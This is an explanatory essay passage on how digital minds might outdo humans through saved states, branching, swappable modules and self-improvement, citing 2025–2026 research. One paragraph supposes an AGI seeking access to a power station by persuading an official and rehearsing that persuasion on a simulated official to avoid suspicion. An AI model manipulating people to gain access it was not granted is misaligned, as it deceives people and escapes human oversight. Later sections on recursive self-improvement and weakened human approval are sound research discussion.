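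### Trading speed for memory

Novalis also complained that people can't choose to think more slowly in exchange for holding more in mind. A language model's operator can make something like this trade, up to the longest context the model can handle. To produce each token, the hardware must read all 140 gigabytes of Llama's weights, plus 33 gigabytes of cache if the context is 100,000 tokens long. If reading memory is the slowest part of the work, the long context makes the model nearly a quarter slower. The operator could instead use the same 33 gigabytes for ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. Sotala suggested that extra parallel hardware might similarly act as a larger working memory for digital minds in general, letting them follow more trains of thought at once.

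People also trade speed for capacity, but they do it outside their heads. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper works slowly but keeps track of far more digits than she could hold in mind. Neither her page nor a model's context has the four-chunk limit of human working memory. But a model may overlook a detail in a long context that it would have used in a short one, so the number of tokens it can hold overstates how much it can work with.

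### Saving an agent along with its work

In practice, the fifth item on the list causes most of the trouble. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools, which it uses in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that can shut down an agent's sandbox and rebuild it later, but only between actions and only if four conditions are met. The agent's conversation and its record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox. Files that matter must be in designated folders. No action can rely on a program or connection that an earlier action left open, and the last action must have finished. If the agent still needs a background server it has started, for example, the system leaves the sandbox running.

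*DeltaBox* (Xu, 2026) also saves the running programs. Successive states of a sandbox are nearly identical, so DeltaBox copies only what has changed. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds of work, and returning to one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average.

Other systems save much less. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found that some restore the conversation and the list of pending steps but leave the files and running programs as they are. An agent restored this way may find that its files contain edits it has no record of making.

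An agent with a complete saved state can resume after an interruption exactly where it stopped. This is the ability novalis wanted, and it already exists for work inside a sandbox.

### Undoing a mistake and replaying the past

A mind that undoes a mistake by restoring an earlier saved state also loses its memory of what went wrong. An agent that deletes the wrong file and then returns to the moment before may well delete it again. The lesson has to be preserved some other way, such as by adding a note to the restored context explaining that the last attempt failed and why. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps its records of conversations and of outside effects when it restores an earlier state. A person remembers a mistake without any such arrangement, but has to repair the damage by hand.

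Replay, by contrast, helps explain why a mistake happened. People looking back on a bad decision have to rely on memory, and the stocking and photograph experiments showed how readily they invent reasons. An engineer with a saved state can rerun the same moment, change one sentence of the context and see whether the error disappears. The engineer must also have stored any outside input, since a web search may return different results next week.

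Replay would also allow cleaner comparisons between two versions of a mind. Both could start from the same state and face the same problem, whereas a human volunteer can't take a test for the first time twice. But many repeats from a single starting point give less information than they seem to. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a formula from survey statistics for how much *n* attempts are worth when attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together:

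n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand attempts provide about as much information about the model's general accuracy as ten independent ones, and more attempts can never provide more than ten independent ones would. A mind that tested itself this way would need to start from many different saved states.

### A rested worker, over and over

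*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposed a way to get more work from emulations of human brains. People's output varies a great deal with fatigue, boredom and distraction, so an emulation's owner could save its state regularly and find the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it do the task, then delete it and use the computing power for a fresh copy. For longer jobs, one copy would first study the material, and the owner would then save its state and start other copies from there to do the individual pieces.

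Shulman thought this might multiply output "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. He had no experiment to support the figure, but arithmetic makes it believable. An emulation that lived a normal life and worked eight hours a day would spend two-thirds of its computing time on sleep, meals and leisure. Removing those would triple its output, even if the rested copy worked no faster than average.

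The scheme requires emulations that accept deletion, and most of Shulman's paper is about how groups of such emulations might arise. The scheme also suits some jobs badly, because much skilled work consists of noticing things over months, and when an owner deletes a copy after an hour, everything it learned is lost except what it wrote down.

Language models gain less from being restored to a rested state because they don't need sleep. Their nearest equivalent to fatigue is a context full of abandoned attempts and irrelevant output, which a user can clear by starting a new conversation with a short summary of the old one.

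### Many branches from one point

Branching could bring the largest gains. A mind that reaches a difficult step could save its state, make 50 copies, let each try something different and keep the best result. Xu built DeltaBox partly for this kind of search. Branches can share the cache for everything before the split, which saves memory. If Llama 3.1 70B has read 100,000 tokens and each of 50 branches adds 2,000 more, the shared cache and the additions take about 66 gigabytes in total, while 50 full copies of the original cache would take over 1,600 gigabytes before adding any new tokens.

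Suppose a mind makes 50 independent tries at a task, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call *coverage*, therefore rises from 5 per cent with one try to about 92 per cent with 50, without the mind learning anything new.

Both assumptions behind that number often fail. The first is that the tries are independent. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average across problems, and the mind has a 10 per cent chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Fifty tries will then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever the chance of success varies between problems, coverage falls below the figure that the simple formula gives for the average chance.

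Repeated tries by one model can solve far fewer problems than its average success rate suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, had an average success rate of 27 per cent on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have been expected to solve 96 per cent of them at least once. The expected figure from the measured success rates was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Using a second model from another developer would not have helped much, since the two models' success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Copies of a single mind started from the same state would probably have even more failures in common.

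### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a success if any branch is right, but a mind that acts on its conclusions has to choose one answer. In Iyengar's example, coverage reached 98 per cent with enough samples, while taking the most common answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick explain that such a vote stops improving because it settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, usually within a few dozen samples. If that answer is wrong, further samples only make the vote more likely to choose it.

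A separate checker can do better than a vote, depending on how often it makes mistakes. Iyengar derives a formula for the case in which the system picks at random among the answers that the checker accepts. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is correct, *t* the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance of accepting any given answer is then s = tp + f(1 − p), and after *N* tries the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

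(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and no number of tries can push the result above it. Applied to the example of 50 tries at 5 per cent, with a checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, the formula gives the following results:

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance of ending with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 90 per cent |
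| 1 in 100 | about 78 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | about 32 per cent |

There are 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so a checker that is wrong one time in ten accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. Using several checkers helps less than one might hope. Iyengar found that on another mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

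*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap with geometry problems. On a set of 441 hard problems, single answers were right 24.17 per cent of the time, and sampling 16 answers per problem found solutions that a single try missed. The researchers' selection method recovered only 12.54 per cent of the gap between majority voting and coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples), compared with 28.86 per cent on an older set of hard problems.

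Much of this evidence comes from models weaker than today's best, which would solve many of the same problems at the first attempt. A stronger model would face the same difficulty on the problems it still finds hard, unless it is also better at checking. In some fields, checking is already close to perfect. A proof assistant, which is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, lets a mind use nearly all of its coverage. Software is harder to check because tests can miss unusual cases, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. There may be no way to check a business plan or an approach to a negotiation until somebody tries it. Branching would therefore give an AGI a much larger lead in mathematics than in politics.

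### The cost of another copy

Each branch needs a running copy of the mind, which is quick and inexpensive to make. Copying the 140 gigabytes of Llama's weights over a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 11 seconds. Sotala contrasts copying a digital mind with raising a child in the United States, which cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years.

Running a copy takes more computing resources than making one. Sotala estimated that a digital mind which took over personal computers as effectively as the best malware writers could run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming that personal computers became a hundred times more powerful and that a mind needed 10^13 operations per second. This estimate leaves out memory. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which is well short of an AGI, needs 140 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. A model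 can be split across many home computers, but they would spend much of their time waiting for one another's results. For now, running large numbers of copies of a capable model requires data centres, whose owners have to pay for the electricity.

Extra copies also help less when the steps of a job depend on one another. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a job runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times faster if a fraction *f* of it can be divided among *n* processors. If 90 per cent of a job is divisible, 50 copies would do it about 8.5 times faster, and even a million copies could not do it more than ten times faster. This formula does not account for how well the copies would cooperate.

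### The world stays as it was

Restoring a mind to an earlier state does not undo its effects outside its own computer. If an agent emails a customer, pays a supplier's invoice and is then restored to a state saved before it did either, it will not remember these actions, but the customer will still have the email and the supplier will still have the money.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents and one of the systems that *Safe to Resume?* examined, repeats every step after the restored point, including calls to outside tools. CrewAI, a similar toolkit, skips tasks that its records show as complete. *Agent libOS* leaves outside services as they are when it restores an agent. When it starts a second copy from a saved state, it also discards the model's pending actions and checks the copy's permissions again.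 Without such rules, ten copies started from a state saved just before a payment could each send that payment.

Careful design can prevent duplicate payments when an AGI restores a saved state, but it can't make other people forget what the AGI did. Suppose an AGI tries to persuade an official to give it access to a power station, and the official becomes suspicious and calls the police. If the AGI restores its state from before the conversation, the official will still remember the request. The AGI would have done better to rehearse the conversation many times with a simulated official, as a chess program examines thousands of lines before it moves. But a chess program can calculate exactly how each move will change the board, while the simulated official would be only as accurate as the AGI's knowledge of the real one.

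## Swapping parts of a mind

A copy of a whole mind includes everything in it, but some of novalis's wishes involved only parts of a mind. A proofreader would turn off her typo-correcting habit for an afternoon, and a programmer would give a colleague only her knowledge of one body of code. Both would need minds made of parts that can be removed, added or swapped.

### What a module is

Psychologists have argued about mental modules since 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor described them as reflex-like, hardwired devices that each process a narrow type of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, later theorists defined modules more loosely and found them in far more of the mind than Fodor had.

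Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend the looser definition, in which a module is a part of the mind with a specialised function, so it takes information in a certain form and processes it in certain ways. For example, a system for judging how many objects are in view can work only on a scene that another system has already divided into objects. Sotala adopts this definition and repeats their point that even a very general rule of logic, "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", is specialised in this sense, because it operates only on if-then statements.

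A part can have a specialised function without being easy to remove. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to a stereo whose wires have separate jobs but cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch chunk would probably damage several functions. They see no reason why modules must be like the snap-in parts of a car engine, as Fodor expected, since a specialised system might stretch across much of the brain. Neurologists sometimes find one patient who has lost ability A but kept B, and another with the reverse pattern. Such pairs are strong evidence that A and B depend on different systems, but nobody can yet restore either patient's lost ability by installing the missing part.

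The argument for a machine advantage depends on snap-in modules. A module is snap-in if the rest of the mind still works after someone removes it, and if a better version can replace it without changes elsewhere.

### Calculators, skill files and other models

A calculator passes this test easily. A language model with access to one sends it "36 + 59" and gets back "95". If the calculator breaks, the model can still write a letter, and if someone installs a faster calculator, nobody has to retrain the model. The swap is easy because so little information passes between the two. A person can use a pocket calculator in the same way, and most people would say that the calculator is not part of her mind.

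Developers also give models *skill files*, written instructions that a model reads into its context before a particular kind of job, such as preparing invoices. Deleting the file removes the instructions completely, and a model from another developer can use the same file because both models read text. But a skill file contains only what someone has put into words, and the model must already be good enough to follow it. A file can tell a model which tests to run on a program, but it probably can't turn a poor mathematician into a good one. People use manuals and checklists in the same way, with the same limits.

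A model can also call a different model and use its answer. Either model can be upgraded without changing the other, so this passes the test too, provided the caller picks the right model for the question.

### How people pass on a skill

When a skill can't be fully explained in a manual, people can pass it on only through teaching and practice. The US Foreign Service Institute, which teaches languages to American diplomats, has found that they need an average of about 2,200 class hours to reach a professional working level in Japanese. Each new diplomat needs about as long, however well earlier ones learned the language.

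Practice may create new modules in the brain. Barrett and Kurzban find it plausible that people can develop dedicated systems for reading and chess, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for them. In someone who reads a great deal, the reading system might branch off from the older one for recognising objects. Existing brain tissue can also change function, as in some blind people, where an area that normally receives signals from the eyes instead receives signals from touch and helps to decode language. So people do acquire new mental parts in some sense, but each brain has to develop them for itself.

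Bostrom thought digital minds could acquire skills by swapping data files. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he adds that this requires standard formats, so it would not work between every pair of machine minds, or among the first emulations of human brains. Sotala considered an extreme case in which a whole population of minds relies on a few shared modules for nearly all its skills, and whatever one mind masters becomes available to the rest. Such sharing depends on how far skills can be separated from the minds that have them, which researchers can now test on neural networks.

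### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. The usual method for making one is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A large language model contains many tables of weights, and a typical one in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. It turns a list of 8,192 numbers, *x*, into another list of the same length. Retraining the whole table, *W*, would mean adjusting 67.1 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables beside it: *A*, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B*, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. The output is then

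Wx + BAx

*A* reduces the input to 16 numbers, and *B* expands those 16 into a correction 8,192 numbers long. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. The adapter's rank is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections but makes the file larger.

Leaving out *BAx* restores the original model exactly, so an adapter passes the removal test. It is also quick to send. Adapters for two such tables in each of Llama's 80 layers would take up about 84 megabytes at two bytes per number. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry them in less than a hundredth of a second, compared with 2,200 hours of classes for a diplomat. But an adapter corrects one particular model's numbers, so it is generally useless to a model trained separately, even one of the same size and shape.

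Developers normally train each adapter on examples of the task. They can instead train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (Ye and Ren, 2021) applied this method to the language model BART-Large and improved its score on a set of unfamiliar tasks by 11.3 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system described in *PRISP* (2026), produces *A* and *B* for each chosen layer from a written description of the task, with no further training.

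Newer systems apply the idea more widely. *MoEGen* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates a different adapter for each input. The hypernetwork in *vSFT* (2026) repeatedly updates an agent's weights while it works, in response to a supervisor's comments. According to the paper, users can store and edit such adapters as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when they need them. This is the closest thing so far to installing a skill on request. But the hypernetwork can draw only on the description and what it learned from earlier tasks, so asking for fluent Japanese will not supply vocabulary that neither it nor the agent's model has learned.

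### Adding up what two models have learned

If two copies of a model have learned different skills, a developer can try to combine them by arithmetic. Let *W₀* stand for the original weights, and *W₁* and *W₂* for the weights after each copy's training. The merged weights are

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

where *a* and *b* determine how much of each change to keep. The trouble is that the changes can conflict. Suppose that one weight starts at 0.50, and that training on code raises it to 0.80 while training on translation lowers it to 0.20. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the changes cancel and the weight returns to 0.50, which suits neither skill. Researchers reduce such conflicts by dropping some of the changes, or by settling which direction a weight should move before they add anything up.

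Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, merged specialist versions of a model with 7 billion weights by averaging their weights. The original model averaged 31.3 points across seven areas such as maths, code and chat, and the merged model averaged 36.9. But when the specialists had also gone through mid-training, a longer stage of training on large amounts of text about their subject, the merged model averaged 6.5 and could barely function. The researchers suspect that the extra training had moved the specialists' weights too far apart.

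Some developers choose the proportions with an evolutionary search, which tries many merging recipes, keeps those that produce the best models, and varies them to make the next batch. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported in 2025 that it had combined a Japanese language model with two mathematics models in this way, and that the result solved more maths problems in Japanese than any of the three. All three came from the same base model, which made them much easier to merge. The search improves only what its tests measure, so untested abilities could get worse without anyone noticing.

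### Functions that share the same weights

A neural network usually has to represent more features than it has numbers to represent them with. Suppose a layer has to represent five features with only two numbers. It can assign each feature a direction in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. When the first feature is present at full strength, its two neighbours each register at 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the other two register below zero. The network can cut off the negative values and ignore the small positive ones, as long as the features seldom occur together. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. In a layer with 8,192 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so the layer can represent far more than 8,192 features. But each feature is spread over much of the layer, so changing a few weights to alter one feature is likely to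 disturb many others.

Larger parts of a network can have a similar problem. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks side by side, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that the experts in an ordinary model of this kind specialised in things like prepositions and definite articles, which occur in text on every subject, rather than in subjects such as chemistry or law. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered the model's score on that subject by about 10 percentage points.

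Some experts seem to be indispensable whatever the subject. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing certain experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 made the models repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. The set of these experts was much the same whether the input was ordinary text, mathematics or code.

Wang and colleagues changed how they trained the model and got parts that separated much more cleanly. They made all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts, assuming that a document usually sticks to one subject. Groups of experts then formed around subjects such as health and American politics, although nobody had labelled the documents. Keeping only a quarter of the experts now lowered performance by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The complete model did about as well as the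 ordinary one overall, though slightly worse on some tests.

The researchers also removed a group of 32 of the 128 experts, trained it further, and put it back. The complete model improved, but did not do as well as the group had done on its own. They call this test preliminary, but it is a fairly direct demonstration of the ability novalis had in mind. The model's makers had planned for this ability from the start of training.

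### Parts that have never met

Two networks can learn the same skill but represent it differently, because they start training from different random numbers and training doesn't require matching parts to represent the same thing. Even copies of one model develop different representations when they train on different material. An expert module from one copy may then produce numbers that the other copy can't use.

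*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep separately trained experts compatible, so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their private data. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model and trains a new expert alongside it. Because every expert learns to work with the same model, the experts also work reasonably well with one another when combined.

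This shared training partner made a large difference. In a trial with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 points. When the researchers trained the experts without the frozen partner, the average fell to 38.8 and the maths score from 51.5 to 19.3.

A larger version combined the public model with seven experts. Some of its scores appear below, along with those of specialist models each trained on only one of the collections.

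| Model | Average over all tests | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Maths specialist | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code specialist | 30.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| News specialist | 32.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Combined model | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The combined model scored a few points below the specialists in maths and code, but it avoided their severe losses on other tasks. Removing the news expert made it worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Keeping the data separate lowered the average score in the four-expert trial. The best combination of separate experts averaged 47.8, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together, although that model also used about twice as much computing power.

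An AGI built along these lines could exchange parts with its own copies and with closely related AIs trained for such exchanges. To gain an ability from an unrelated AI, it would have to call that AI or train itself on that AI's answers. Bostrom expected much the same limit.

### Side effects

Changing one ability often damages others. Morrison and colleagues trained an expert on maths instructions alone, alongside a frozen expert that preserved part of the original model. The maths score rose from 23.6 to 33.6, but the chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7. Adding general instructions to the training raised the chat score to 40.9 and the maths score to 41.9.

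With that precaution, the researchers built a model from experts in maths, code, tool use and safety, plus the frozen original. They then replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and on problems with checkable answers. The code score rose by 16.5 points, while scores in every other area changed by less than 2 points. Only the new expert and the small router needed training. This is the best evidence so far that a part of a neural network can pass the replacement test.

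However, the experts were less self-contained than that result suggests. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 in its own area when the researchers froze the layers that handle the model's vocabulary, and 46.4 when they let those layers change. Learning the skill therefore required changes outside the expert, so the researchers had to average the experts' different versions of the shared layers when combining them. The complete model also scored 38.7 on chat, about 10 points below the original. Upgrading the original model also means retraining every expert.

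These are all small models, far weaker than today's leading systems. Larger networks might use their extra room to keep functions further apart or to add more connections between them, and experiments at this scale can't show which is more likely.

### A sense for computer code

Sotala suggests that a mind able to design its own modules, and not just swap existing skills, might give itself abilities that no other mind has. Sotala argues that specialised modules are far more efficient than general ones because they can exploit the regularities of their subject, while a general problem-solver faces endless possible solutions. A mind that designed its own modules might eventually outperform people in any field, even on hardware no better than a brain, and would benefit most from a better module for designing modules.

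Bostrom makes a similar argument from human vision. Seeing a room requires an enormous amount of computation, yet it feels effortless, unlike geometry homework, because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A mind with equally good machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those just as easy.

The most detailed proposal is Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a sense for computer code, which Sotala describes. Vision partly serves to detect what stays the same when appearances change. A blue cup reflects different light at noon and under a yellow lamp, yet it looks blue both times. A codic cortex would do the same for programs. For example, each number in the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, is the sum of the two before it. One program can find the fiftieth number by calling itself to work out the forty-ninth and forty-eighth, and so on back to the start. Another can start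 at the beginning and keep track of the last two numbers. The two programs look quite different, and a novice has to work out that they give the same answers, whereas a mind with a codic cortex would see this directly.

Recognising that sameness would be useful, but a good sense for code would also have to register how much work each program does. The program that calls itself makes tens of billions of calls to reach the fiftieth number, while the other needs about fifty additions. Such a sense would make mistakes, because computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. These mistakes are no reason to dismiss the idea, since human vision is extremely useful despite its illusions.

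A stronger objection is that nobody may need to design such a module. Language models have become good at programming by training on large amounts of code, without anyone building in a sense for it. If they have developed specialised machinery for code, it formed through a great deal of practice, much as Barrett and Kurzban suppose a module for reading might. An AGI could train itself in the same way, probably much faster than a person could, but it would be learning a skill rather than designing a new sense.

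### Whether outside tools do the same job

People already use tools to make up for mental abilities they lack. A programmer who can't see whether two programs are equivalent can run both on a thousand inputs and compare the results, then use another tool to measure which is slower. AI systems use the same tools. If these tools give most of the benefit of a new module, the ability to install one inside a mind matters much less.

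The main disadvantage of an outside tool is that little information passes between it and its user. A person reads perhaps 250 words a minute, while each layer of Llama 3.1 70B passes 8,192 numbers to the next for every token. This hardly matters for a sum, because the question and the answer are both short. It could matter a great deal when the specialised part and the rest of the mind must constantly adjust to each other, as vision and movement do when a person reaches for something they see.

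Shi and colleagues' four-expert trial allows a rough comparison between building experts into a model and calling on separate ones. The researchers also tested two systems in which a small language model sent each question to whichever separate specialist seemed most suitable. In maths, the public model scored 8.1, the better of these systems scored 41.5, and the model with built-in experts scored 51.5, so most of the gain was possible without building the experts in. When a different model chose the specialist, the maths score was only 21.5. In coding, calling a separate specialist was slightly better, at 20.7 points against 18.2, but the built-in experts had the higher average over all subjects, 46.7 against 40.8.

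## Rewriting one's own software

A mind that could rewrite its own software could correct its own faults, then improve the methods it used to find them, without waiting for someone else to make a better part. People can't do this even with faults they understand well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, with the fins spreading away from the line. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has checked with a ruler that the two are equal.

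Human vision can adapt to some changes. Someone wearing prism glasses that shift the view sideways will at first miss when she reaches for a cup, but with practice she reaches accurately again. Her brain makes this correction through its own learning process, and she can't direct that process to remove a visual illusion of her choice.

Novalis's programmer has a different problem. She knows she should neutralise dangerous characters but can't make herself think of it every time. A language model can fail in the same way. A reminder in its context makes it more likely to neutralise them, but it will still sometimes skip the step. An ordinary software library that does this is more reliable, for the model as well as the programmer. What a mind gains by changing itself therefore depends on which part of its software it changes.

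### Four things an AI could change

An AI system built around a neural network has four parts that it might change:

- *Its instructions and tools*: the text in its context and the programs it can call.
- *The program code around the network*, which decides what goes into the context, when to call a tool and what to do with the result.
- *Its weights.*
- *The training method for a successor*, including the new network's design, its data and the code that runs the training.

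Voyager, an agent that researchers at Nvidia and several universities described in 2023, wrote itself new tools for playing the game Minecraft. For each new task, such as making a pickaxe, it used the language model GPT-4 to write a short program and correct it until it worked in the game. Voyager stored the program in a library and reused it in later tasks. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

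The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, changes the code around the network. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real programs, so the newer system tests its changes instead. It starts with a simple programming agent and keeps an archive of every version that works. In each round it picks a version from the archive, a language model proposes a change based on that version's failures, and the agent edits its own code to make the change. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks.

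After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second set of tasks. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. These changes improved how the agent used its language model, but the model's weights stayed the same, as did the procedure for choosing versions from the archive.

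SEAL, from researchers at MIT (2025), changes a model's weights. The researchers gave a model with 7 billion weights a passage and had it write its own study notes, such as a list of things the passage implied. They trained the model on these notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Notes that led to better answers became examples for training the model to write better notes. Accuracy rose from 33.5 per cent when the model trained on the passages alone to 47.0 per cent when it trained on the improved notes. Training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent. But as SEAL learned new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. The researchers supplied the questions and the training procedure, which the model could not alter.

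Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works partly on the training of successor models. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the method taught in schools and 49 by a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method of the same kind for complex numbers that takes 48. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

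AlphaEvolve came closest to self-improvement when it made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. People chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the answers, and Gemini's data and overall design did not change. AlphaEvolve's developers called such gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

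More recent systems have gone further in some respects. The hypernetwork in vSFT (2026), described in the previous section, keeps updating an agent's weights while the agent works. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes asking a commercially available AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt that didn't explain how to proceed. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, as one would expect given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer takes this as evidence that AI can carry out most of the steps, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

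### Whether a successor counts as the same mind

Training a successor may not seem like self-modification, because a network trained from scratch starts with random weights and inherits only what its designer put into the design, the data and the training code. It is not a modified version of its designer, just as a child is not a modified version of a parent.

One participant in the LessWrong exchange, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, thought it made no difference whether an AGI could improve rapidly by changing its own source code or by making a new AGI that built on itself. This is correct for anyone who has to compete with the result, since a more capable opponent is equally dangerous either way. But the difference matters a great deal to the original AGI, because a better successor helps it only if that successor has roughly the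 same goals.

Researchers also disagree about how much the AI must do alone to count as "recursive self-improvement". In a 2026 note, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. In a working group Conitzer attended at a conference in October 2026, members weren't sure what to call a process in which the AI does everything except supply hardware and approve the next step. If the people approving the steps no longer understand them, their approval may give them little control. Conitzer compares them to a judge who sees that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk" and will probably never overrule it.

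### When one improvement leads to another

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself for 80 rounds without setting off runaway improvement. Whether a system's improvement runs away depends on how much each change helps it find the next one. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange suggested comparing powers of 0.9, which shrink toward zero, with powers of 1.1, which grow without limit.

Suppose an improvement makes a system better at research, and that this leads to further improvements worth *k* times the original. Those lead to others worth *k*², and so on, for a total of

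1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches but never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit, passing 10 at the eighth term and 1,000 before the fiftieth. After three terms, though, the totals are 2.7 and 3.3, which would be very hard to tell apart with today's measurements of AI progress.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this idea into a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Gains compound across development cycles when the number is above 1. According to the paper, the number can exceed 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if the number never exceeds 1.

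How fast the gains grow also depends on the length of each cycle. With *k* at 1.1, the gains double in size roughly every seven cycles. That takes seven years if a cycle means training a new model for a year, and less than two months if it means a week of changes to the surrounding code. The sum counts only the improvements that earlier ones cause, so a system with *k* below 1 still improves as long as people or the system itself keep doing research.

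### How hard software is to improve

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In its example, a hypothetical AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two AGIs.

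If the second doubling takes six papers, two AGIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AGIs finish in a month and a half, and with the same ratio the third takes about five weeks. Each doubling then comes faster than the last, and the workforce in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling requires fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

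Forethought summarises this as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative research on it doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. In this model AI systems do all the research, so doubling software capacity doubles research effort, and *r* therefore plays the same role as *k* in the sum above.

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of the following figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The last is a rough estimate by Forethought.

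| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

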